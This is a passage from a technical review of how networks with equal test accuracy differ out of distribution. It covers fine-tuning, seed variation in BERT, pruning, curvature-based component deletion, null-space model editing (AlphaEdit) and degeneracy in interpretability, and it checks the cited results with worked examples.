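Most of the experiments so far changed the weights deliberately, but ordinary practice also produces networks with different weights and nearly equal test accuracy, for example when someone fine-tunes a pre-trained network in two different ways or repeats a training run with another random seed. How much these networks differ on realistic new data depends on how that data differs from the training data. Among 100 language models with test accuracies within 1.2 percentage points of each other, accuracy on one kind of sentence ranged from 0% to 66%. Among 1,000 image classifiers, the standard deviation of accuracy on sketches was only about a quarter of a percentage point.

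### How fine-tuning distorts features

To adapt a pre-trained network to a new task, one can train only the output layer (linear probing) or all the weights (full fine-tuning). Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared the two. Their theory uses a linear network,

f(x) = vᵀBx

where B turns the input into a few features and v is the output layer. As with the first-layer weights discussed earlier, training leaves B unchanged in directions orthogonal to the data, so inputs in those directions keep their pre-trained features. Here the unchanged values are useful, because they come from pre-training rather than a random draw. The trouble is that the output layer adjusts to the features that did change, and then multiplies the unchanged ones too.

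For example, let f(x) = v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), with the true rule 2x₁ + 2x₂ and pre-trained features b₁ = b₂ = 1. The only fine-tuning example is (1, 0) with target 2. Linear probing raises v to 2, which is correct on every input. Full fine-tuning from v = 0 changes both v and b₁. Gradient flow keeps v² − b₁² at its initial value of −1, so training ends at v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60. The output on (1, 0) is correct, but b₂ is still 1, so the output on (0, 1) is 1.25 instead of 2.

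Both solutions lie on the curve vb₁ = 2 with b₂ = 1. Moving along this curve multiplies v by a number and divides b₁ by the same number, which preserves the output on the training input but changes it on (0, 1). Dividing b₂ by that number too would make the change a symmetry, which preserves the output on every input.

Stopping early doesn't help in this example, because v rises from 0 to 1.25 and never passes through 2. More generally, Kumar and colleagues prove a lower bound on OOD error that holds throughout fine-tuning when the test inputs vary outside the span of the training data. With perfect pre-trained features and a randomly initialised output layer, the bound is positive under mild conditions on the angles between the features and the data, while linear probing reaches zero OOD error. The bound weakens as the pre-trained features get worse. Full fine-tuning can repair imperfect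 features for the ID data, and Kumar and colleagues prove that it then has lower ID error than linear probing.

They suggest linear probing first and full fine-tuning afterwards. In the example, v is already 2 when full fine-tuning starts, so the loss is zero and nothing moves. For imperfect features they have no proof that this works, but it did well in their experiments:

| Fine-tuning data | Test data | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | Probing, then fine-tuning |
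|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, collected in nearly the same way | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10, images from another dataset | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| Some species in each of 17 animal groups | Other species in the same groups | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| Satellite images of North America | Africa and Europe | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
| Sketches | Photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
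| Six datasets | Ten shifted test sets, average | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
| Six datasets | ID test sets, average | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |

The clearest comparison of networks with nearly equal test accuracy is on CIFAR-10. Full fine-tuning reached 97.3% on its test set and the two-stage method reached 97.5%, but their accuracies on STL-10 differed by 8.3 points. The averages across datasets are harder to interpret because about a third of the out-of-distribution gap between full fine-tuning and linear probing comes from the sketch dataset, where full fine-tuning was also less accurate on in-distribution images.

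The evidence for the mechanism is mixed. Even when Kumar and colleagues used OOD accuracy to choose the stopping point and learning rate, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% and linear probing 67.1%, as the theory predicts. They also found that fine-tuning moved the features of the animal photographs by an average distance of 0.0188 for ID images and 0.0167 for OOD images. The theory predicts that OOD features move less, but it also predicts, in the linear case, that the features of inputs orthogonal to the training data don't move at all, and here the OOD features moved 89% as far as the ID features. Photographs of other species presumably share most of their input directions with the training images. The two-stage method moved the features less than a tenth as far as full fine-tuning, so it may help mainly by keeping them close to their pre-trained values.

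Later evidence shows that differences between pre-trained features can fade during fine-tuning. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, fine-tuned pairs of image networks that had the same architecture but different pre-trained weights. The two networks in each pair reached similar accuracy, though one sometimes learned faster at first. Chou and colleagues measured accuracy on the new task itself, so the result doesn't show whether the OOD gap that Kumar and colleagues found would also fade.

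### A hundred BERTs

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early transformer for text, on the MNLI dataset to judge whether one sentence implies another. All copies started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples.

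On held-out MNLI examples, accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a test set designed to detect models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, but "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor".

| Sentences on which the word-overlap shortcut fails | Lowest accuracy | Mean | Highest accuracy |
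|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| With a prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| With a relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| With a conjunction | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Guessing would give 50%, so even the best copies were only moderately good. The copies failed differently on the passive row, where every copy got nearly all of the sentences wrong. Variation between copies is therefore better evidence that the data left something undetermined than a large OOD error, which can occur even when the copies behave alike.

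### Stress tests for underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) based a general test on this distinction in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Every well-trained network should use a misleading cue in the training data if it improves ID accuracy, and so fail in the same way, but when several rules predict equally well, arbitrary choices such as the seed determine which one a network learns. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors with similar accuracy on held-out ID data.

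One of their examples is an epidemic model with a transmission rate β and an infectious period D. Early in an epidemic, almost everyone is still susceptible and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only this difference. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 per day and D = 10 days and when β = 0.7 per day and D = 2 days. But under the standard equations, the share of the population infected at once peaks at 30% with the first pair of values and under 5% with the second.

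D'Amour and colleagues' genetic example is more relevant to null directions. Many genetic variants often occur together, so a linear model can shift weight from one variant to a correlated one with little effect on its predictions. They built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure, each using different representatives from the same clusters of correlated variants. The predictors performed about equally well on British participants in the UK Biobank. Performance varied far more on non-British participants, and its rank correlation with performance on the British test set was only 0.135. Correlations between variants can differ between populations, so a direction that is nearly null in one population can change predictions in another. Because the model is linear, a direction that is null for a small step is also null for a large one.

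"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" tests deep networks by retraining the same model with small changes, usually only a new seed, and checking that in-distribution (ID) accuracy stays the same. The 50 ImageNet networks of one type reached 75.9%, with a spread of 0.11 points. Stress tests then compared accuracy between subgroups, measured it on shifted data, or changed an input in a way that should not affect the answer. Variation between the retrained networks on these tests counted as evidence of underspecification only if it was large, systematic and hard to predict from ID accuracy. The paper reports such evidence in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, but describes some of it as subtle.

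Accuracy on shifted photographs can vary little between seeds. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 1,000 ImageNet classifiers that differed only in seed. To separate real differences in accuracy from the luck of which images a finite test set contains, he subtracted the variance one would see if each network's errors on different images were independent. The remaining standard deviation was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet images, 0.071 on the re-collected ImageNet-V2 and 0.257 on sketches. The spread on sketches is more than seven times the in-distribution spread, but it would seldom affect a choice between two networks.

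Accuracy can also stay the same while individual predictions change, as in the null-space walks. In *Representational Multiplicity Should Be Exposed, Not Eliminated*, Heljakka, Trapp and colleagues (2022) therefore measured how much the predictions for each image varied between seeds. On small-image datasets, this variation depended on the learning rate and batch size, even though they stopped every run at the same accuracy.

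### Why different seeds are indirect evidence

Two networks trained with different seeds differ along null and symmetry directions, but also along directions that change in-distribution outputs while leaving average accuracy about the same. A typical pair of the BERT copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the held-out MNLI examples. Null directions can't account for their disagreement on the rest, and whatever caused it may also have caused some of the variation on HANS.

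The copies may also be too far apart in parameter space for null directions around a single copy to explain their differences. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and others that copies that did well on word-overlap sentences lie in a different basin of the loss from those that did badly. McCoy and colleagues likewise attributed the variation to many equally attractive local minima. A straight line between basins crosses a region of higher loss, so the whole difference between two such copies is not a null direction, though part of it may lie along null directions.

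A more direct test would be to take the difference between two copies' parameters, keep only the part that leaves the MNLI outputs unchanged, and add it to one copy in small steps, with corrections to keep those outputs fixed. If that copy's accuracy on HANS moved towards the other's, null directions would explain at least some of the gap.

### When ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy

The main reply to these results is that OOD accuracy usually follows ID accuracy closely. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, evaluated more than 3,000 models, including deep networks, nearest-neighbour methods and random forests. They plotted OOD accuracy against ID accuracy after a probit transform, which converts each accuracy into the point on a standard normal curve below which that share of the area lies. For example, 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes 1.64. On many shifts, the models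 fell close to a straight line:

| ID data | OOD data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a re-collected test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 456 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | Added fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |

Changing the size of the training set, the length of training or the regularisation moved models along the line but hardly ever off it.

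Even when R² is high, models with equal ID accuracy can differ in OOD accuracy. At an R² of 0.99, the scatter around the line is a tenth as large as the overall spread of OOD accuracies. If that spread has a standard deviation of 0.5 in probit units, the scatter is 0.05, or nearly 2 percentage points at an accuracy of 70%. The analysis also compares accuracies rather than individual predictions.

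Miller and colleagues show how a linear relation between the probits of ID and OOD accuracy can arise with two classes of points scattered equally in every direction around opposite means. The shift rescales the means by α and the scatter by γ, and moves the means in a random direction. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the weights of any linear classifier trained independently of it, so this movement has little effect on accuracy. The probit of the OOD accuracy is therefore close to α/γ times the probit of the ID accuracy. With α/γ = 0.7, an ID accuracy of 95% corresponds to an OOD accuracy of 87.5%.

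The linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy breaks down if the shift changes the relative amount of variation in different input directions. Photographs vary much more in some directions than in others, so adding equal noise in every direction changes these relative amounts. On CIFAR-10 images with such noise, R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the images.

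The two-weight example from the start shows how null directions could produce this pattern. With w₁ = 1, we classify by the sign of the output and add noise of variance 1 to both coordinates of the training input (1, 0). The network is right 84% of the time with w₂ = 0, 81% with w₂ = 0.5 and 67% with w₂ = −2. If the noise affects only x₁, the direction in which the data vary, all three networks are right 84% of the time. The CIFAR-10 comparison is consistent with this explanation, but the models differed in many other ways, so it doesn't isolate the effect of null directions.

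Miller and colleagues found the largest exception in tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data, where staining and imaging differed. Models with 95% ID accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new slides. Large variation remained after averaging each model over ten runs, so the variation isn't due to seeds alone. Strong data augmentation reduced it. Similarity among test examples may add to the variation, since in a CIFAR-10 experiment, building the test set from altered copies of fewer images increased the OOD spread. The same effect may occur in HANS, because each of its subcategories repeats one grammatical construction, so a small change in a network can flip many answers at once.

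Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can even make ID and OOD accuracy negatively correlated. This fits the earlier calculation in which noisy targets caused a large error in the weight on a nearly constant input.

Pre-training can also move models off the line, because the extra data may contain information about the shift. On wildlife camera photographs, networks pre-trained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained from scratch, but on satellite images both followed the same line. This effect may help explain why the two ways of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 differed by 8 points on STL-10, even though Miller and colleagues found an R² of 0.995 for that shift.

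### Measures that predict transfer to new classes

Most of these comparisons predate 2025. Chou and colleagues (ICLR 2026) found that other measurements on ID data predicted some kinds of OOD performance better than ID accuracy did. They trained five types of network on CIFAR-10 with different optimisers, learning rates, weight decay and seeds. Training accuracy was always above 99% and test accuracy between 88% and 95%. They then froze each network and trained a new output layer on CIFAR-100, which has different classes.

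Their measures describe the cloud of feature vectors that the images of each class produce. They ask how many random projections of the features one needs to keep P classes linearly separable at least half the time. That number is

N = PD / [Ψ(1 + 1/R²)]

Here D is the effective dimension of the clouds, R is their effective radius, and Ψ measures how efficiently the network has compressed them, on a scale from 0 to 1. Across training settings, Chou and colleagues found correlations of 0.68 to 0.95 between D and accuracy on CIFAR-100, depending on network type. The correlations for ID accuracy were 0.12 to 0.76. Networks with low D and Ψ tended to transfer worse, perhaps because they had discarded features that weren't needed to distinguish the original classes.

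They also applied the measures to 20 ImageNet architectures, each available with an older set of weights and a newer set that had higher ImageNet accuracy. The set with higher D and Ψ transferred better in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), compared with 37% for the set with higher ImageNet accuracy.

This gap is less impressive than it looks. The 37% appears to cover all 20 architectures, while the 126 comparisons cover only 14. For 13 of those 14, the geometric rule chose the older weights. Judging by the published accuracies, always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons, or 67%. On the largest vision transformer, the rule was right on only one of nine datasets.

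The result doesn't contradict Miller and colleagues, because it concerns new classes and a retrained output layer. When Chou and colleagues tested their networks on corrupted CIFAR-10 images with the original classes, in-distribution accuracy was the best predictor, though it wasn't always reliable.

There is less recent evidence on language models. Chou and colleagues cite Li and others (2025), who predict OOD behaviour in language tasks from attention patterns on ID inputs. No one seems to have published a counterpart to the 100-BERT experiment for the large language models of 2025 and 2026.

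### Which shifts separate networks of equal accuracy

A simple bound accounts for much of the contrast between these results. If two networks disagree on a fraction p of in-distribution inputs, and the shift makes no kind of input more than c times as common, then they disagree on at most a fraction cp of the shifted inputs. With p at 1% and c at 3, their accuracies on the shifted inputs can differ by at most 3 percentage points.

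Re-collected test sets such as ImageNet-V2 contain roughly the same mixture of images as the original, so c should be small for most kinds of image. HANS consists of constructions chosen because shortcuts that work on MNLI fail on them. With p at 7%, a gap of 66 points requires some kinds of sentence to be at least nine times as common in HANS as in MNLI, which can easily happen when a test set repeats one rare construction. Large differences are therefore most likely when the shift concentrates on rare cases, breaks a correlation that held in training, or adds variation in directions where the training inputs hardly varied.

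If two networks agree on every ID input, p is zero, and so is the bound for any finite c. The networks can then differ only on inputs that the ID distribution never produces, such as digits with inverted colours. If two BERT copies already disagree on some ID inputs, they can also disagree on rare sentences, and null directions need not be involved.

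## Removing, editing and interpreting weights that the data do not seem to use

Moving a network's weights along a direction that changes nothing on one dataset may still change its predictions on other inputs. This matters for several methods that use a dataset to identify unimportant weights. Engineers delete these weights to make networks smaller, researchers overwrite them to insert new facts, and some interpretability researchers propose to leave them out when explaining how a network works. In image classifiers, deleting 90% of the weights reduced accuracy far more on noisy photographs than on clean ones. In a language model, deleting the flattest components left most logical reasoning intact but reduced accuracy on school arithmetic problems by a third.

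### Pruned image classifiers

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero. In the two-weight example, pruning w₂ keeps every training output the same but changes the output on (3, 4) from 5 to 3, much as weight decay does. The new output is correct only if x₂ is irrelevant.

The usual pruning method deletes the weights closest to zero, which are not necessarily the ones that the data leave undetermined. Weight decay makes the two groups overlap more, because it shrinks any weight that the data do not constrain. But once such a weight is near zero, deleting it changes the network's output very little on any input. In a network trained with weight decay, the deletions that noticeably change the output are therefore mostly of weights that the data constrain weakly.

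Deleting single weights and retraining can also move a network along a null direction that mixes several weights. Suppose two pixels are equal in every training image and the network computes x₁ + x₂. If we delete the second weight and retrain, the first weight doubles and the network computes 2x₁, which gives the same output on every training image. If we add independent noise of variance 1 to each pixel, the standard deviation of the output is about 1.4 for the original network and 2 for the pruned one. The weight decay penalty is smaller for the original network, since 1² + 1² is less than 2², but retraining can't recover that network because pruning fixes the second weight at zero.

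Hooker, Courville and colleagues measured the effect of pruning on a 50-layer ImageNet classifier in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019). They gradually deleted the smallest weights during training, so that the remaining ones could adapt, and used weight decay throughout. The table gives average accuracies for ordinary test images and four kinds of corrupted ones.

| Weights deleted | Ordinary images | Brightness | Elastic distortion | Gaussian noise | Impulse noise |
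|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 69.5% | 57.1% | 45.4% | 42.2% |
| 70% | 75.0% | 67.5% | 55.1% | 42.0% | 37.9% |
| 90% | 72.6% | 64.1% | 52.8% | 32.9% | 25.3% |

They conclude that pruning makes networks more sensitive to distribution shift. But the pruned networks were also worse on ordinary images, so we would expect them to lose some accuracy on corrupted ones too. The probit scale from the previous section helps to separate the two effects. With 90% of the weights deleted, accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.13 probit units. It fell by about the same amount, 0.10 to 0.15 units, on nine of the twelve corruptions with published figures, including blur, fog and JPEG compression, but by 0.33 to 0.47 units on the three kinds of random noise.

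So the extra fragility is specific to noise, which adds variation along input directions where photographs hardly vary. Noise of this kind also broke the linear relation between ID and OOD accuracy in the comparison by Miller and colleagues. The pattern fits the example of the two equal pixels, but it doesn't prove that null directions are responsible, because the pruned networks came from separate training runs and differ from the unpruned ones along other directions too.

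Hooker and colleagues also tested ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 natural photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong. At the highest pruning level, accuracy fell from 0.89% to 0.36%, or from about 67 correct images to 27. They report this as a relative drop of 60%, but the counts are so small that the result adds little evidence.

Pruning also changed predictions on ordinary test images. For each image, Hooker and colleagues compared the most common prediction among 30 pruned networks with the most common among 30 unpruned networks. With 90% of the weights deleted, the two differed on 5,136 of the 50,000 images. The unpruned networks classified only about 40% of these 5,136 images correctly, and many of the images showed several objects or belonged to a class that is easily confused with another.

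The evidence is much weaker at lower pruning levels. Deleting 30% of the weights changed the most common prediction on 1,819 images, but rounding the weights to 16 bits changed it on 2,019. Rounding changes a typical weight by less than 0.05%, so the top predictions for most of these images were probably nearly tied, and the most common one could differ between any two groups of 30 networks. The class-level results have a similar problem. Hooker and colleagues tested whether each of the 1,000 classes had gained or lost accuracy relative to the average, using a 5% significance level, which should produce about 50 false positives. They found 68 affected classes with 30% of the weights deleted, 170 with 50% and 637 with 90%. Heavy pruning clearly harms some classes more than others, but it also lowers overall accuracy.

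An 8-bit version and a version with 30% of the weights deleted both reached 76.46% overall accuracy, but the 8-bit version had more affected classes, 119 against 68. This comparison doesn't clearly support their suggestion that storing weights at lower precision does less selective damage than pruning.

In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) examined the common practice of repeatedly deleting weights and retraining as long as test accuracy does not fall. They found that pruned networks approximate the original well, but that the share of weights one can delete without losing performance varies greatly between tasks, including tests on out-of-distribution data and noise. A pruning level that preserves test accuracy may therefore be too high for the conditions in which the network is used. They take this variation as a reason to doubt how overparameterised networks really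 are.

The full title of *A Winning Hand* (2021) makes the opposite claim, that compressing deep networks can improve their OOD robustness. Both claims can be true because pruning sets weights to zero, which helps if a weight's old value was noise and hurts if it carried information or cancelled the effect of another weight.

### Deleting the flattest parts of a language model

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) ranked the components of a language model's weight matrices by approximate curvature and deleted the flattest. This tests whether flat directions are unnecessary more directly than pruning by size, which does not measure curvature.

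The full Hessian of a large model is out of reach, so they used an approximation called K-FAC. Let W be a weight matrix, a the activation vector that it multiplies, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the result Wa. If we add a small multiple t of the matrix uvᵀ to W, where u and v are unit vectors, Wa changes by t(v·a)u. To first order, the loss on that token changes by t(u·g)(v·a). The curvature along uvᵀ, as measured by the Fisher information, is the average of (u·g)²(v·a)² over many tokens. K-FAC replaces this average of a product by the product of two averages:

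curvature along uvᵀ ≈ E[(u·g)²] × E[(v·a)²]

These two averages can be computed from two matrices of modest size, the averages of ggᵀ and aaᵀ. If these matrices have eigenvectors uᵢ and vⱼ with eigenvalues λᵢ and μⱼ, the curvature along uᵢvⱼᵀ is λᵢμⱼ. W is a weighted sum of the components uᵢvⱼᵀ, with coefficients Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ. Merullo and colleagues kept the components with the highest curvature, enough to make up a chosen share of the total curvature, and set the other coefficients to zero.

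They applied this to OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose training data are public. They measured curvature on about 20 million tokens and edited two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of three layers, keeping 60% of the curvature. They compared this with BalancedSubnet, which learns which individual weights to delete so that the model forgets a given set of memorised passages but still predicts other text well.

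| Test | Original | Flattest components deleted | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorised training passages | 99.9% | 3.4% | 6.0% |
| Reciting memorised historical quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% | 60.0% |
| School arithmetic problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| Trivia from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| Trivia with a source text supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| Science questions with the key fact supplied | 88.8% | 89.4% | 88.4% |
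| True-or-false logical expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |
| Perplexity on other text (lower is better) | 19.0 | 22.8 | 23.6 |

The losses on arithmetic and factual recall do not come from general damage to the model. BalancedSubnet left the model slightly worse at predicting text than deleting its flattest components did, but much better at arithmetic and recall. In one arithmetic problem, the model with its flattest components deleted wrote out the same reasoning as the original, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Recall fell most for rare facts. Accuracy on naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% relative to the original, while accuracy on naming a country's largest city hardly changed.

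The gain on logical expressions is less certain than the losses. The reported percentages are all multiples of 0.4, which suggests that the test had 250 questions and that the gain came from 12 of them. Average accuracy across 27 reasoning tasks, including this one, fell from 49.9% to 47.5%, largely because of tasks that involve counting or arithmetic.

The deleted components were flat only compared with the others. Together they accounted for about 40% of the total curvature in the edited matrices, and deleting them raised the average loss per token by 0.18, so they affected predictions on ordinary text.

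Even a much smaller average curvature would not mean that a component has no effect. An average of squares is exactly zero only if every term is zero, so a component with zero curvature would have no first-order effect on any token in the sample. But a component with a small average can still have a large effect on a few tokens. Suppose one component has a curvature of 100 on one token in 10,000 and zero on the rest, while another has a curvature of 0.05 on every token. Their averages are 0.01 and 0.05, so the method deletes the first one sooner, even though the predictions on some tokens depend heavily on it.

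According to Merullo and colleagues, the model stops reciting memorised passages because different passages depend on different directions. The loss on a single passage is sharply curved along the directions it depends on, but each direction looks flat when the loss is averaged over many passages. Components that many inputs share keep a moderate curvature, so they are not removed.

The K-FAC approximation may strengthen this effect. Suppose (u·g)² and (v·a)² are both 100 on the same one token in every 10,000 and zero elsewhere. The average of their product is 1, but K-FAC uses the product of their averages, which is 0.0001. It would make a specialised component look 10,000 times flatter than it is.

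Deleting a component moves the weights by a distance |Cᵢⱼ|, so for a quadratic loss the damage is ½λᵢμⱼCᵢⱼ². Ranking components by λᵢμⱼ alone ignores this distance, and can lead to deleting a large coefficient before a small one whose deletion would have done less damage.

The memorised passages come from the model's own training data, so this experiment does not test OOD inputs. It shows that flat components can control behaviour on rare inputs the model has already seen. A shift that makes such inputs common would reveal the difference, as the HANS sentences did for the BERT copies.

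Deleting flat components can also improve accuracy. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with random labels on 10% of the training images. The model gave 81.6% of the mislabelled images their memorised random labels. After they deleted the flattest components in two layers, this fell to 3.5%, and accuracy on held-out images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The components stored errors here, but in the language model they also stored facts and arithmetic, and their curvature does not distinguish the two cases.

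### Writing new facts into the null space

Model editing changes what a language model outputs about a particular subject without retraining it. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that requires every edit to lie in the null space of facts that should stay the same. The method therefore depends on directions that have no effect on one set of inputs but change the model's outputs on another.

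The edit treats a feed-forward weight matrix W as a lookup table. A subject and a relation, such as "the capital of France", produce an activation vector k, called the key. The matrix maps k to a vector Wk, called the value, which later layers use to produce the answer. To change a fact, one chooses a new value v₁ for its key k₁ and finds a change Δ such that (W + Δ)k₁ = v₁.

We can write the two-weight function as a matrix with one row, W = (1, 0.5). The fact to keep is that the input (1, 0) gives the output 1, and the edit is to change the output on (3, 4) from 5 to −5. The smallest change to W that makes this edit is (−1.2, −1.6), but it also changes the output on (1, 0) from 1 to −0.2. If we allow only changes along the null direction (0, 1), the required change is (0, −2.5). The weights become (1, −2), which give −5 on (3, 4) and still give 1 on (1, 0).

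In general, let the columns of K₀ be the keys to protect and let P be the projection onto the vectors perpendicular to all of them. Then PK₀ = 0, so adding ΔP to W leaves every protected value unchanged. Because Wk is linear in W, this holds for steps of any length, unlike a null direction of the whole network. AlphaEdit chooses Δ to minimise

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPK₂‖²

where K₁ and V₁ hold the new keys and values, and K₂ holds the keys of earlier edits. The first term inserts the new facts, the second keeps the change small and the third protects the earlier edits.

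Fang and colleagues built K₀ from 100,000 facts drawn from Wikipedia. A key has far fewer entries than that, so an exact null space may not exist. They treated every eigenvector of K₀K₀ᵀ with an eigenvalue below 0.01 as null. The protected values can therefore change slightly, and the error grows with the length of the step.

They inserted 2,000 deliberately false facts into the 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA3 and compared AlphaEdit with MEMIT, an earlier method that balances new facts against old ones without the projection:

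| Measure | Before editing | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answer preferred to the old one | 7.9% | 65.7% | 98.9% |
| Same, with the question rephrased | 10.6% | 64.7% | 94.2% |
| Success on related facts that should not change | 89.5% | 51.6% | 67.9% |

The first row is good evidence that directions that are nearly null on 100,000 facts can still control the model's output on other facts. The new questions are similar to the protected ones, since both concern ordinary facts, so the effect can appear without very unusual inputs.

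The third row shows the limits of the protection. AlphaEdit did better than MEMIT, but success on related facts still fell by 21.6 points. The calculation for a single edit suggests why. Without the two penalty terms, the edit changes the value at any other key k by

(v₁ − Wk₁) × (k₁ᵀPk)/(k₁ᵀPk₁)

The change is zero for a protected key but large for any other key that resembles k₁ within the null space. The test uses the same relation with subjects closely related to the edited one, and their keys are likely to be similar. In the two-weight example, the edit that changes the output on (3, 4) also changes the output on (3, −4) from 1 to 11.

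The formula also shows that the edit Δ must be large when k₁ has only a small component outside the protected keys, because k₁ᵀPk₁ is then small. For example, lowering the output by 10 on the input (3, 0.1) requires changing w₂ by −100.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, closely reproduced the figures for AlphaEdit in the table, but not the original scores for text consistency. They then raised the number of edits to 10,000. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits, the largest number in the original tests, and got worse after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also reduced scores on general language tasks and changed which requests the model refused, a behaviour that a sample of Wikipedia facts does not protect.

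The limited size of the null space may be part of the reason. In the two-weight example, the null space has one dimension and the first edit uses it up. Any later change to the output on (3, −4) would have to undo that edit or alter the protected fact. A language model has a much larger null space, but it is still finite, and AlphaEdit computes it only once, from a fixed sample. Small errors from directions that are only approximately null may also add up over thousands of edits. Suresh and Hariharan's results do not separate these causes.

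### Leaving null directions out of an explanation

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the algorithm that a network implements from its weights and activations. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) argues that weights with no influence on the computation make this harder, and proposes finding a description of the network that stays the same when those weights change. The null-space walks support this concern, because they greatly changed a transformer's internal representations while its outputs stayed nearly the same. An explanation built on the original representations would describe only one of many ways to produce those outputs.

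To count the parameters that matter, they use a behavioural loss, which is the function-matching loss of the null-space walks without the factor of ½, averaged over the training data. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings whose behavioural loss is below ε. The effective parameter count is

N(ε) = 2ε × d(log V)/dε

For the two-weight function, the behavioural loss is 2.5(w₁ − 1)², which is below ε when w₁ is within √(ε/2.5) of 1, whatever the value of w₂. If we limit w₂ to a fixed range, the volume is proportional to √ε, so N is 1, the number of weights that affect the loss. N resembles effective dimensionality, but it also works where the Hessian is uninformative. For a single weight with loss w⁴, the Hessian is zero at the minimum, but N is ½ because changing w still raises the loss.

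The idea comes from singular learning theory, a Bayesian theory of models in which many weight settings give the same function. The standard theory takes ε to zero, but Bushnaq and colleagues keep ε above zero, so that networks whose outputs differ only slightly count as the same.

They identify three kinds of degeneracy, all defined on the training data:

| Kind of degeneracy | Free directions that it creates | New inputs that would expose them |
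|---|---|---|
| A linear relation holds among a layer's activations | One for each neuron in the next layer | Inputs whose activations break the relation |
| The output does not respond to some combination of the next layer's inputs | One for each activation in the layer, at least for small steps | Inputs on which the later layers do respond to it |
| Two ReLU neurons are active on exactly the same inputs | Two for each pair | Inputs that activate only one of them |

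Training images confined to a subspace are an example of the first kind. A dead neuron combines the first and second kinds. The neurons in ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) are an example of the third kind if x₁ and x₂ are always positive in training.

One can't always remove several free directions together. If the loss is w₁²w₂² and both weights start at zero, changing either one alone has no effect, but setting both to 1 raises the loss to 1. If we counted each free direction separately, we would conclude that no parameters matter here, when one effectively does.

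The interaction basis is their practical method for handling the first two kinds. It changes the coordinates in each layer, dropping directions that the activations do not occupy and directions that do not affect the output. It is also meant to minimize connections between adjacent layers. When the step from one layer to the next is linear, each coordinate connects to only one coordinate in the next layer. Bushnaq and colleagues do not prove this for nonlinear layers, and they conjecture that the result will be easier to interpret.

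A smaller description of a network can be accurate on the training data and wrong on other inputs. Suppose again that the network x₁ + x₂ is trained on images in which the two pixels are always equal. The description 2x₁ uses one connection instead of two and gives the right output on every training image. But on the image (3, 1), the network outputs 4 and the description gives 6.

Bushnaq and colleagues recognise that the weights they treat as free may affect outputs outside the training distribution. They argue that weight decay pushes those weights towards zero, so variation in the activations along a new direction does not affect the network's output. In the example, weight decay leads to equal weights, so the output depends only on the sum of the pixels. Describing the network by that sum is as simple as describing it by 2x₁, and is also correct on (3, 1). For the first kind of degeneracy,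 a good choice of coordinates and enough weight decay can therefore make the simpler description correct on new inputs too.

This answer doesn't cover neurons that are active on the same inputs. When x₁ and x₂ are both positive, the simplest description of ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) is x₁ + x₂. But on (3, −2), the network outputs 3 and the description gives 1. Weight decay would favour ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which needs smaller weights, but that function also differs from x₁ + x₂ wherever the sum is negative. The answer also fails for networks trained without weight decay, such as one that keeps its random initial values along the bulk.

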